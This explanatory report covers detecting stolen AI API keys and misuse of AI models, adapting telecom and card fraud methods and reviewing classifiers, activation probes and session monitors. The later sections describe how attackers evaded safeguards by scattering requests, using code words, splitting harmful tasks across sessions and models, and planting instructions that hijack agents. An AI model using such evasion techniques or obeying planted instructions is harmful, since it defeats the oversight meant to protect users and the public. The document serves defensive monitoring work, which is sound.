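The precision figures also depend on an unusual test set, which contained only cards with at least one fraudulent transaction. About 2.3 percent of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with roughly 0.014 percent in the full data. If the first version of the model had the same detection and false positive rates on all cards, its precision would fall from 41 percent to about 0.4 percent. The actual figure might be higher, since cards with no history of fraud may produce fewer false alarms, but the test set included none of those cards.

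The base rate of fraud is also very low for payments in general. The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority put fraud at about 0.002 percent of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024 (ECB, 2025). This figure covers all types of payment, including large bank transfers.

Evidence on how many genuine customers this affects is weaker. According to Javelin Strategy's *Overcoming False Positives*, about 15 percent of legitimate US cardholders had a payment wrongly declined for suspected fraud in a single year. The declined payments totaled $118 billion, which overstates the loss because many shoppers will have paid another way. Riskified, which sells fraud prevention to merchants, sponsored that paper. Javelin Strategy's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* gives a much lower figure for 2017, 6.7 percent of consumers. The difference may reflect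 better detection or a different way of counting.

Both figures count people, each of whom makes many payments. Someone who makes 200 card payments a year would have about a 7 percent chance of at least one false decline even if banks wrongly refused only 0.035 percent of genuine payments.

More recent figures come from merchants' own estimates in the Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), an industry association survey. Merchants rejected an average of 5.2 percent of online orders on suspicion of fraud, and about two-thirds of them put their false positive rate between 2 and 10 percent. If they meant a share of all orders, many of them think a large part of what they reject is genuine, but if they meant a share of rejected orders, they think nearly all their rejections are right. Merchants may not know which is true, because genuine shoppers who go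 elsewhere rarely come back to prove that their orders were legitimate.

### Measuring a detector by the work it creates

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right, is a poor guide when harm is rare. The detector in the invented example is right 99.0 percent of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.99 percent of the time. *A Comparison Study of Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2019) uses a set of 284,807 real card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, so a detector could also score 99.8 percent there by calling every transaction genuine.

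That study instead used the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. This is a better measure of how well a detector separates the two groups, but it doesn't account for the base rate. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) points out that as fraud becomes rarer, precision gets worse but the curve keeps the same shape.

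Most of the graph is also irrelevant to a provider. In the invented example, precision reaches one half only when the false positive rate is below about 0.0095 percent. On a graph ten centimetres wide, that region is about a hundredth of a millimetre across. Two detectors could have almost the same area under the curve and perform very differently there. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* reports a related objection from the statistician David Hand, that the area averages over different weightings of the two kinds of mistake. A provider has only one weighting, even if it doesn't know exactly what it is.

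The number of cases people can review is easier to estimate. If the million organization-days all fall on the same date and each review takes ten minutes, reviewing all 10,094 alerts would take more than 200 people a full eight-hour day. If the provider has enough staff for only 1,000 reviews a day, the detector's usefulness depends on how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring cases are harmful.

A detector can do well on other measures and still have low precision among the cases that people review. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 alerts, and the original detector ranks its alerts so poorly that its top 1,000 include only 30 harmful cases. A second detector has the same false positive rate and detects fewer of the 100 harmful cases, only 70, but ranks 60 of them in its top 1,000. Reviewers would find twice as many harmful cases using the second detector, despite its lower detection rate. With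 a fixed number of reviews, the detector with the highest precision among the reviewed cases always finds the most harm, at least if all harmful cases count equally.

*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (Khaleghpour and McKinney, 2026) uses this kind of measure because analysts can often review only a limited number of the riskiest alerts. The Fraud Detection Handbook, an online guide, recommends a version that counts cards instead of transactions, so that a detector gets credit only once for each stolen card. An AI provider could count organization accounts or keys for the same reason.

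Counting every case equally would still repeat the mistake that made BBVA's first new model so expensive. If a company can estimate the harm in each case, it can also estimate how much harm would remain after its reviewers have done all the investigations it can afford.

A company can achieve high precision if it is willing to miss most of the harm. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, tested several models on synthetic transactions, about 0.1 percent of which were laundering. Their best single model, with a strict threshold, raised 72 alerts on 1.43 million transactions, and 64 were correct. But if laundering was as common in the test period as in the full dataset, there were about 1,400 cases, and the model missed more than 95 percent of them.

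Synthetic data at least lets researchers count the misses, but a real provider would struggle to do so even by checking a random sample of unflagged cases. In the invented example, only 5 of the 989,906 unflagged organization-days are harmful, so a team that reviewed 10,000 of them at random would have about a 5 percent chance of finding even one harmful case.

### Screening in two stages

The usual way to reduce false alerts is to run a cheap filter over everything and have a slower, more expensive reviewer, either a person or a larger model, check what the filter flags. Online merchants do something similar. In the Merchant Risk Council's survey, they sent an average of 21 percent of orders to human reviewers, who declined 18 percent of those orders.

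Suppose the original detector serves as the filter, and a reviewer correctly flags 90 percent of the harmful cases it receives and wrongly flags 2 percent of the innocent ones. If their errors are independent, about 86 of the 95 true alerts and 200 of the 9,999 false ones remain after review. Precision rises from 0.94 percent to 30 percent, but the reviewer misses about 9 harmful cases, in addition to the 5 that the filter never passed on.

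This result depends mostly on the assumption that the filter and the reviewer make mistakes independently, which is often wrong. A company that tests its clients' networks for weaknesses sends requests that look like an attack to a simple filter, and perhaps to a careful reviewer too. The only innocent cases that reach the reviewer are those the filter wrongly flagged, and these are likely to be harder than average. The table shows what happens if the reviewer still wrongly flags only 2 percent of innocent cases overall, but a larger share of the ones that reach it.

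| Share of the filter's false alerts that the reviewer upholds | False alerts remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 200 | 30% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 4% |
| 100% (complete overlap) | 9,999 | 0.8% |

In the last row, the second stage makes precision slightly worse because the reviewer dismisses some true alerts and no false ones. A provider that tests its reviewer on a random sample of customers would measure the same 2 percent error rate in all three cases, so it needs to test the reviewer on the filter's false alerts.

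Overlap does less damage among the harmful cases. If the cases the filter catches are also the easiest for the reviewer to recognize, the reviewer will dismiss fewer of them, and the two stages together could catch as many as 90 instead of 86.

Adding more detectors that look at the same data may achieve little. Nahimana and Gaba combined the scores of several kinds of model that all used the same transaction records. The combination raised 65 alerts, of which 59 were correct. Compared with the best single model, it raised two fewer false alarms but also five fewer correct alerts. A second stage is more useful if it adds new information, such as the customer's answer when the provider asks whether the customer expected the extra traffic.

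Waiting can also provide new information. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting times instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all. For instance, a provider might act only if its detector flags the same account two days in a row. If the detector's results on the two days were independent, the false positive rate would fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the detector would still catch about 90 percent of thieves who were active on both days, and nearly half of the double alerts would be correct. But an account that looks odd today for an innocent reason will often look odd tomorrow too. Waiting also gives the thief an extra day, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates needed only hours.

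## How do phone companies and card issuers spot a thief using a genuine customer's account?

Phone companies and card issuers compare new activity on each account with what that customer usually does and with what thieves usually do. Many of the methods come from phone companies in the 1990s, when criminals were cloning mobile phones. A cloned phone gave the network the same identification as the owner's phone, so the companies had to look at behaviour. The intruder's requests likewise carry the retailer's key.

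### Calls that one person could not have made

*Adaptive Fraud Detection* (Fawcett and Provost, 1997) describes two simple checks for mobile phone fraud. Phones at the time broadcast their identification numbers without encryption, and a thief who copied them into another handset could make calls that the network billed to the victim. A collision check looks for two calls on one account at the same time. A velocity check looks for consecutive calls from places too far apart for one person to have made both, such as a call from Los Angeles 20 minutes after one from New York.

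When Fawcett and Provost tested both checks on calls from the New York area, the alarms were usually right, but on many days of fraud neither check raised one. Phone companies had thought the checks were reliable. The checks work only if the owner and the thief make calls at nearly the same time, so they are unlikely to catch a thief using the account of someone who keeps a phone for emergencies and hardly ever makes calls.

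Neither check transfers well to API keys. The retailer's software may use one key on hundreds of servers in several countries, so simultaneous requests from Virginia and Frankfurt aren't a sign of theft. A second location is suspicious if the customer uses the key on only one server, but the provider has to know that. The checks work better for a login that belongs to one person, although a virtual private network can make someone in Madrid appear to be in Chicago.

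### Learning from past thefts

Fawcett and Provost, who worked for the telephone company NYNEX, first tried to classify individual calls as fraudulent or legitimate. This didn't work. A call from Brooklyn is normal for someone who lives there and odd for someone who lives in Boston, and even honest customers sometimes make strange calls. Their eventual system, DC-1, instead judged all of an account's calls on one day together, against that account's own history. They built it in three steps:

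1. A program examined 879 accounts with more than 500,000 calls. Within each account, it looked for rules that separated the thief's calls from the owner's. One example is that night calls from the Bronx were fraudulent, which might be right 89 percent of the time on a particular account. The program found 3,630 rules that applied to at least two accounts, and kept 99 that together covered the accounts well.
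2. The program turned each rule into monitors, which measure how far an account is above its normal level. Each monitor first recorded 30 days without fraud. If a customer averaged five minutes of night calls from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, a night with 15 minutes would score (15 − 5) / 2 = 5.
3. The program learned how much weight to give each monitor, added up the weighted scores, and raised an alarm if the total passed a threshold. The 99 rules produced 198 monitors, but the final system needed only 11.

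The first step works within each account because pooling calls from all accounts can hide the pattern. Fawcett and Provost imagine that half the customers live in New York and half in Los Angeles, and that thieves use each group's numbers to call from the other city. Calls from New York are then no more likely to be fraudulent overall than calls from Los Angeles, but within any one account, the calls from the other city are obviously fraudulent. Similarly, a provider can learn almost nothing from a debugging request in pooled traffic, because so many customers write software, but the same request is odd on a shopping assistant's API key.

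The test used 5,000 account-days, a fifth of them fraudulent, and the researchers repeated it ten times with different accounts. They assumed that a false alarm cost $5 of an analyst's time and that missed fraud cost $0.40 a minute. The table gives average results with each detector's threshold set to minimize cost.

| Detector | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 80% | $18,111 |
| Collision and velocity checks | 82% | $17,578 |
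| Best single DC-1 monitor (evening calls) | 85% | $7,940 |
| Total usage only | 85% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | 88% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | 91% | $5,403 |
| DC-1 plus the hand-built methods | 91% | $5,078 |

Two detectors that learned their rules from pooled calls cost more than $8,600 each, even after the researchers gave them account-specific monitors. This is good evidence that learning from individual accounts helps.

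More surprisingly, a detector that flagged only unusually heavy calling achieved nearly nine-tenths of DC-1's savings. But the cost of raising no alarms implies that thieves averaged about 45 minutes of calls on each fraudulent day, enough to stand out on most personal phones, whereas the retailer's intruder adds only 0.4 percent to the day's traffic. Fawcett and Provost also discarded days with less than five minutes of fraud because the labels on those days were unreliable, so their test provides little evidence about very small thefts.

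Fraud was also far more common in the test than in practice. At its lowest-cost threshold, DC-1 misclassified about 450 of the 5,000 account-days. Even if only 40 of those errors were false alarms, its false positive rate would be 1 percent, which is much too high when theft is rare. The results are better evidence of which signals are useful than of how many alerts a provider would get.

### Why a small theft disappears in a large total

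Suppose a company sends about 1,000,000 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 50,000, and a thief with the company's key sends another 5,000. A detector that watches only the daily total can't pick out the theft, because 5,000 requests is a tenth of a standard deviation, and if the totals follow a bell curve, 46 percent of ordinary days are at least that far above average.

Now suppose the company runs its software on one cloud service, and only about 50 requests a day come from anywhere else, perhaps from developers working at home. If the thief is also outside that cloud service, the thief's 5,000 requests raise this daily count to 5,050. Even if the count normally had a standard deviation as large as 50, the increase would be 100 standard deviations.

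The thief sent the same number of requests in both cases. What matters is whether the provider can find a part of the traffic that the thief uses heavily and the owner hardly uses. These are some of the ways a provider could divide an account's requests:

| Signal | A change that might suggest theft | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Network of origin | Requests from a rented server when the customer has always used one cloud service | A move to a new host |
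| Client software, the program that sends the request | A general chat program on a key that only a custom application has used | A developer testing a new program |
| System prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | Instructions that are missing or unrelated to the product | A rewritten prompt |
| Tool set, the actions the software lets the model request | Running commands, on a key for a support assistant | A new feature |
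| Model choice | The most expensive model, on a key that has only used a cheap one | A trial of a better model |
| Hours | Steady use while the customer's shoppers are asleep | An overnight job, or a launch abroad |
| Token mix, the balance between text sent and text generated | Long answers from an application that gives short ones | A new kind of document |

The telephone studies did not test any of these, so their value for AI keys is a reasonable guess. Each also has at least one innocent explanation, and a thief can imitate some of the information, such as the name of the client program, because the customer's own software supplies it.

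Dividing the traffic more finely creates more chances for a false alarm. If a provider watches 1,000 streams in each account, and each stream has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on a given day, an innocent account has about a 10 percent chance of at least one that day. DC-1 reduced this problem by discarding most of its monitors and keeping those that had proved useful on past thefts.

Customers can help by giving each program its own key, or its own workspace where the provider offers them. Someone who steals the support assistant's key then has to imitate the support assistant to avoid notice, rather than any one of a dozen programs. The normal use of each key is also steadier, and so easier to learn.

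Card issuers divide up spending in a similar way. A single $90 purchase is unremarkable, but an eighth within an hour may be suspicious. Whitrow and colleagues (2008) proposed summarizing a card's recent transactions to detect such patterns, and *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) builds on their approach. Its features include the number and total value of a cardholder's transactions in 24 hours, and the same figures for the payment terminal. The terminal's figures are useful when a thief uses each stolen card only once or twice. The AI equivalent is to count requests by source address as well as by key, since one address that uses forty unrelated customers' keys is suspicious even if each key is rarely used.

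Comparing an account with its own past can also mislead, since every retailer's assistant gets busier before Christmas. *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2017) applies peer group analysis to card accounts. The issuer finds accounts that have behaved alike and flags one that departs from the rest. The same method might flag a retailer whose traffic doubled in December, but only if other retailers' traffic had not doubled too.

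### Account signatures

AT&T's early detectors used fixed thresholds, such as a maximum number of minutes to a particular country in an hour. A limit low enough to catch fraud on a small firm's line set off constant alarms on a large firm's, so the company added separate limits for different hours, days and countries. *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (Becker, Volinsky and Wilks, 2009), a history by AT&T statisticians, describes one system that ended up with about 30,000 thresholds and still did not treat customers individually. In 1995, AT&T researchers began to replace the thresholds with account signatures, which are continually updated statistical summaries of how each account normally behaves.

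*Detecting Fraud in the Real World*, by Cahill, Lambert and colleagues, explains the mathematics of a similar system at Lucent Technologies, the equipment maker that owned Bell Labs. Each customer's signature is a set of histograms. One might record the share of the customer's calls in each range of lengths, and another the share at each time of day. If incoming calls are more common at peak hours, the signature can include separate histograms for peak and off-peak calls. In one application, the researchers reduced 33 gigabytes of call records for about 1.5 million customers to 200 bytes per customer.

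After each call, the system updates the histogram:

new share = (1 − w) × old share + w × x

Here x is 1 for the new call's category and 0 for every other category, and w is the weight of the new call. If w is 0.05 and evening calls make up 10 percent of the signature, another evening call raises their share to 14.5 percent, while a daytime call lowers it to 9.5 percent. Each share is an exponentially weighted average, so older calls count for less. After ten more calls, a call has about 60 percent of its original weight.

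A weight that suits a household's phone would make a busy account's signature lose older activity too quickly. Becker and colleagues say that AT&T divided the weight by the base-2 logarithm of the number of calls per week. That adjustment would be far too small for the retailer, which sends seven million requests a week. A starting weight of 0.05 would fall only to about 0.0022, so the signature would mostly reflect the last 450 requests, or 40 seconds of traffic. A provider would do better to update such an account's signature from hourly or daily totals.

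To decide whether a call is suspicious, Cahill and colleagues compare two probabilities:

score = log(F(x) / A(x))

A(x) is the probability of a call like this under the account's signature, and F(x) is its probability under a fraud signature, which the company builds from known fraud cases. A positive score means the call looks more like fraud than like the customer. If the retailer's assistant starts answering in Danish, A(x) is small, but F(x) is probably small too, because few thieves need answers in Danish. A request to an expensive model from a rented server could be just as unusual for the retailer but much more typical of thieves, so it would get a higher score.

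The system must not update the customer's signature with the thief's calls. With w at 0.05, after fourteen fraudulent calls in a row in a category the owner had never used, that category would make up more than half of the signature, and the thief's next call would look normal. Cahill and colleagues therefore update the signature with calls that have negative scores and leave out those with high scores. If the score is positive but small, the system decides at random whether to update, and the chance of an update falls as the score rises.

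This rule leaves two problems. First, a patient thief may be able to change the signature slowly. Becker and colleagues describe fraudsters who kept their calls short at first and lengthened them once nobody had intervened. Second, if an honest customer launches a product whose requests look like theft, the system will leave those requests out of the signature and continue to raise alarms about them until someone checks with the customer and tells the system that the new traffic is genuine.

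DC-1 needed 30 days of clean history, but a signature-based system can start working from the first call or two. It gives a new account a starting signature based on legitimate customers whose first calls were similar, so it can also detect subscription fraud.

There is little public evidence of how well signatures work. Cahill and colleagues explain how to measure detection and false alarms but give no results for their own system. Becker and colleagues say signatures worked well and that AT&T's system had been running for about ten years, which suggests the company found it worth keeping. Fawcett and Provost complained in 1997 that phone companies and vendors guarded this kind of information closely.

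### How much evidence are ten requests?

Suppose a provider examines ten requests on a key. Six come from a type of network that accounts for 2 percent of normal traffic and 60 percent of thieves' traffic. Each of these six is 0.60 / 0.02 = 30 times as likely to come from a thief as from a normal user. Each of the other four is only 0.40 / 0.98, or about 0.41, times as likely. If the requests are independent, the provider can add the natural logarithms of these ratios:

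6 × ln(30) + 4 × ln(0.41) ≈ 16.8

This corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 keys is stolen, the odds are about 2,000 to 1 that this one is. The provider seems justified in blocking the key immediately.

But the requests are not independent, because a program usually sends all its requests from the same place. If one of the customer's developers started a test on a rented server this morning, all six could come from that test, and after seeing the first, the provider should expect the other five. If the six requests count as one observation and the other four as another, the likelihood ratio is only about 12, and the odds of theft are about 1 in 800.

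The right answer is probably between these extremes, and the provider can estimate it by counting something larger than a request. It could measure how often a normal account has a burst like this in a day, and how often a stolen one does. If the rates were 1 percent and 30 percent, the ratio would be 30, whether the burst contained six requests or six thousand. DC-1's use of whole account-days has the same advantage. Cahill and colleagues also average the scores of an account's recent suspicious calls instead of adding up the scores of every call.

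The 2 percent figure is also an average across customers, and some companies may send all their traffic from that type of network. For those companies, the six requests are no evidence of theft, so the comparison should use the account's own signature wherever there is enough history.

### Connections between accounts

A thief who uses many accounts may leave too little evidence on any one of them, so AT&T's researchers also studied whom each customer called. In *Communities of Interest* (2001), Cortes, Pregibon and Volinsky describe a small graph for each phone number, containing the numbers it exchanged the most calls with. They usually kept nine in each direction and combined the rest into a single "other" entry. They updated the graphs daily with the same kind of weighted average, so that old contacts gradually dropped out.

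Fraudsters tended to be close to other fraudsters in these graphs. The researchers ranked new accounts, a week after activation, by how many known fraudulent accounts were in their communities. In 105 cases they gave to AT&T's investigators, accounts with more fraudulent neighbours were more likely to be fraudulent, though the relationship was noisy.

Cortes and colleagues also used the graphs to look for people who had lost an account for fraud and opened another with a stolen identity. Such a person will often keep calling the same people, so they compared new accounts with a library of recent fraud cases. They gave more weight to rarely called numbers, because two accounts that call the same three private numbers may well belong to one person, while many unrelated people call the same airline.

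All of an AI provider's customers send their requests to the same place, so the provider has to link accounts through other details, such as source addresses, payment cards or unusual system prompts. The hacktivist who switched among stolen keys might have been visible as one address, or one set of instructions, that moved between unrelated companies. As with phone numbers, rare links are more informative than common ones. Thousands of customers may share an address that belongs to a large cloud service, so that address is weak evidence that two accounts are connected.

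Guilt by association is riskier with stolen keys than it was in AT&T's study. The accounts in that study were new, and one close to several fraudulent accounts could easily belong to another fraudster. If a key is linked to a known thief because the thief used it, the account's owner is a victim. The provider should treat the link as a reason to warn the customer, at least until it has evidence that the customer is involved.

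### Finding where the theft began

Card issuers also look for a common point of compromise, a place where many fraud victims used their cards before the fraud began. If they find the shop whose terminal was copying cards, they can replace the other customers' cards before thieves use them.

*BreachRadar* (Araujo, Almeida and colleagues, 2020) explains why the obvious ways of finding the place where card details were stolen work badly. Counting the victims who shopped at each place can wrongly implicate a large supermarket, simply because it serves so many people. Ranking places by the share of their customers who became victims can wrongly implicate a small one, because a kiosk with six customers can reach 50 percent by chance.

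Their method begins by dividing the blame for each stolen card equally among the places where its owner used it. It then estimates the probability that each place was compromised:

probability = (blame + 0.2) / (cards + 15.2)

The added numbers make the method start from the assumption that any given place is probably innocent. A kiosk that receives the full blame for 3 of 6 cards gets an estimate of 15 percent, while a shop with the full blame for 200 of 600 gets 33 percent. The method then divides each card's blame again in proportion to these estimates, and repeats this until the estimates settle. A dishonest shop remains under suspicion even if its victims also made many visits to honest shops.

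To test this, Araujo and colleagues added artificial points of compromise to real card data. When each card used at a compromised place had only a 10 percent chance of being defrauded, the method found more than 90 percent of those places, with precision above 90 percent. They then doubled the number of victims by adding cards with no connection to these places. The method still found about 75 percent of the compromised places at a precision of 50 percent. This harder test is probably closer to the situation with AI keys, since many owners expose their own keys and share no point of compromise with other victims.

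An AI provider could look for a vendor, gateway or code library that many victims had used. After the March attack on LiteLLM, a provider that noticed several thefts among LiteLLM users could have warned the others. But unlike a card issuer, which has a list of every shop where a card was used, a provider does not know everywhere a customer has stored its key. It may recognize a gateway from the way requests arrive, but it would have to ask the customer about a contractor's laptop or an automated testing service.

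This kind of detection is more useful when the response is cheap. Araujo and colleagues estimate that replacing the cards used at suspicious places would have saved more than $2 million over six weeks, assuming that each replacement cost $10, even though only 17 percent of the replaced cards would otherwise have been defrauded. Replacing an API key may cost a company much more than $10, especially if nobody is sure which programs use it, but sending a warning costs little.

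### Where keys differ from phones and cards

A phone line mostly reflects the slowly changing habits of a person or an office. But one API key may serve a support assistant, a translation job and an engineer's experiments, so its signature is an average that may not describe any of them. Most ordinary requests could then look slightly odd, and a thief's might not stand out. A separate key for each use solves much of this problem, but the customer has to create the keys.

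Agents make it harder to define normal behavior, even for a single program. A coding agent might read documents on Monday, then get a new task and run thousands of tests on Tuesday, with different tools and a different token mix. A new model can change how every customer's agents behave on the same day. A provider could rely more on signals that change less often, such as the network of origin, and compare the customer with similar ones. If it instead makes the signature adapt faster to these changes, the signature will also adapt faster to a thief's behavior.

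The largest difference is how anyone learns that a theft took place. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* explains that human investigators label a card transaction as fraudulent after consulting the cardholder. Fawcett and Provost's labels also came from customers, who had disputed calls on their bills. These labels had errors because the company and the customer usually agreed on a range of dates without discussing each call. Some of the first rules the program learned were artefacts of the refund process, which had erased certain fields in the records of disputed calls. But Fawcett and Provost had labels for hundreds of accounts, and Becker and colleagues regard the millions of customers who read their bills as an excellent fraud detector.

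AI customers can't dispute individual requests, and METR took weeks to notice even a large theft. A provider will therefore have few confirmed cases from which to build a fraud signature. Most of those cases will be large or reckless thefts, so the resulting score would be best at finding similar ones.

AT&T relied on people to make up for some of the weaknesses of its software. Becker and colleagues preferred many simple detectors to one complicated model, and found lists of known bad numbers were among the best. Analysts investigated the detectors' leads, often by calling the customer. They reached verdicts quickly enough for the statisticians to keep improving the detectors, and the team could add a new one in as little as 45 minutes. Becker and colleagues also thought usually only a person could weigh continuing fraud against the damage from cutting off a business's phones.

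An AI provider can ask its customers too, and their answers would supply some of the missing labels. The questions need to be specific enough to answer. Most companies could not say whether 1,005,000 requests in a day was the right number, but an engineer could probably say whether the support assistant is supposed to run commands from a rented server in another country.

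## How can harm be detected when each request looks ordinary?

Account signatures help when someone new starts using an old key. They are much less useful against a front company, which may have behaved the same way since it signed up, or a rogue developer whose requests come from the usual computer. To detect either, a provider has to work out what the requests are for by reading the prompts and the model's answers, where its contracts allow that.

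Checking a single prompt and its answer takes so little computing that providers can do it for all traffic. Reading whole sessions, or everything an account did in a month, can reveal harm that no single exchange shows, but it takes more computing and may require keeping customers' data for longer. Human investigators can use the most information but have time for only a few cases.

### Checking each exchange

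A content classifier is a model trained to score text for a particular kind of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic developed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

An earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got around it by scattering pieces of a request through a longer text, or by having Claude answer in code words that looked innocent without the prompt. The newer exchange classifier checks each answer together with its prompt while Claude is still writing. Tricks like these also make the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 percent to 49 percent in one case and 32 percent in the other.

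The exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run than the earlier system. Anthropic cut the cost by having a smaller model screen everything and pass about 10 percent of traffic to the larger one. The final version replaced the small model with a probe, which the next part explains.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Testers' attempts | Share of customer traffic refused |
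|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then large | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system had the fewest serious jailbreaks per attempt, but the counts are too small to show that it is safer than its predecessor. If the two were equally safe, testers would have found about 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. The evidence that cost fell is much stronger.

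Anthropic measured the 0.05 percent in a trial of the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system flagged that share of all requests, including harmful ones, so the figure isn't strictly a false positive rate. But since almost all traffic is innocent, the false positive rate can't be much higher. At that rate, the retailer's million requests a day would produce 500 refusals. The retailer would probably see far fewer because shoppers rarely ask about pathogens, but a virology laboratory could see many more.

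The figure also covers only one family of harms, which does not include phishing or fraud. No one knows what share of the harmful requests in that month's traffic the system caught.

### Reading the model's activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for harm. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

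They trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word would not trigger it. They gave the most weight to the tokens it scored as most harmful. Otherwise, the probe would learn to rate a harmless opening as partly harmful because some conversations that began that way later turned harmful.

In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a separate classifier, whose score is then combined with the probe's. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's rankings differed more from a separate classifier's than those of two separate classifiers did from each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks.

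But that test used only attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether the two stages wrongly flag the same innocent requests. They do report that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

Only a company that runs the model can use a probe, since no one else has the activations. Like a classifier, a probe can detect harm only in the conversation the model is processing.

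### Why splitting a task works

Suppose a harmful project needs five pieces of work, and innocent people regularly ask for each of them. Someone who requests all five in separate sessions may send exactly the same words as five innocent customers. If so, no classifier that reads one exchange at a time can tell the two situations apart, because no single exchange shows that one person requested all five.

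In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt considered an attacker who gives the difficult but innocent parts of a task to a strong, well-guarded model and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model with few safeguards. The strong model's provider may therefore never receive a harmful request. The combination produced harmful results much more often than either model alone. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) used questions that strong models refuse and weak models can't answer, and again found that splitting tasks helped the attacker.

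Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three ways of giving nine models the same two harmful projects. They counted an attempt as successful if the assembled results met at least half of a checklist. Success averaged 18.7 percent when they sent all the parts in one prompt, 26 percent when they sent them one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4 percent when they sent each part to a fresh session. Splitting did not noticeably help with two of the models, and the averages could easily change because they come from only two projects. The experiment measured whether the models would do the work, but not whether a provider would notice afterwards.

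Real attackers split their work too. Anthropic describes an Iranian developer of surveillance malware. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards did less well when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A group in Yemen that was developing guidance software for rockets and missiles also spread its work over many sessions, and the safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests.

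### Monitoring a whole session

A session monitor reads a conversation as it grows. This matters most for agents, which may take dozens of actions in one session. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. In some, a user had split a harmful task into steps, and in others, an outsider had planted instructions in material the agent read.

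The table gives results for four monitors, each allowed to flag at most 10 percent of innocent sessions. A flag counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it has carried out the overall goal.

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks caught | Split tasks caught at the right time | Hijacked agents caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, seen alone | 78% | 33% | 82% |
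| The purpose of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | Could not stay within 10% false alarms |
| The agent's latest action, with the conversation as context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Passages that another model has picked out | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

The monitor that saw one message at a time still caught most of the split tasks. In these transcripts, the agent eventually does something that looks bad even on its own, such as mailing stolen data to an attacker. An attacker who splits the work between sessions or accounts can keep the provider from seeing that last step.

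The second monitor resembles one that Chen and colleagues proposed in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), in which a lightweight model reads the conversation so far and judges where it is heading. It did very well on split tasks but performed close to chance on hijacked agents. The innocent transcripts in the hijacked-agent half of the test contained the same planted instructions, which the agent had ignored, so a monitor that reacts to alarming text will flag both innocent and hijacked transcripts.

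Other monitors had a milder version of this problem. Pramod and colleagues also tested conversations in which the model refused at the first harmful step. In most cases, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these conversations. A retailer could therefore be blamed for shoppers' attempts that the model had already refused.

Nearly all the badly timed flags on split tasks came too early, often during preparatory steps. An early flag may still help if it leads to a review, but blocking a customer at that point is hard to justify. A late flag may be useless because stolen data can't be retrieved.

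The 10 percent false-alarm rate is also far too high for screening all of a provider's customers. If 1 in 10,000 sessions were harmful, only about one alert in a thousand would be correct, even for the monitor that caught 96 percent. One model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the outcomes of their actions, so the results are better for comparing monitors than for predicting how any would perform on real traffic.

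Session monitors can require a lot of computation. One that rereads the entire conversation after every message reads 5,050 messages, counting repeats, in a 100-message session, about 50 times as many as one that reads each message once. A provider can reduce the computation by storing intermediate results, or by monitoring only sessions that a less computationally demanding check has flagged.

### Summaries of summaries

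No model can read everything a busy account does in a month, so a provider has to condense it. In 2025, Anthropic described a method called hierarchical summarization for monitoring models that operate a computer for their users. A model summarizes each session, then summarizes those summaries. A reviewer can start with a page about the whole account and go back to the sessions behind anything that looks odd. This can expose harm that comes from repetition, such as an account that clicks on advertisements thousands of times.

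Clio, a system that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, summarizes individual conversations from many accounts without identifying details, groups similar summaries, and has a model name each group. Anthropic built it mainly to learn how people use Claude, but a group of near-identical conversations spread across many accounts can also reveal a coordinated spam operation.

Both methods need at least one model call per session, and both depend on the first summary. If that summary leaves out a detail that seemed harmless, the later stages can't recover it without going back to the original. This is a particular problem with split tasks, because almost every important detail seems harmless when it is first summarized.

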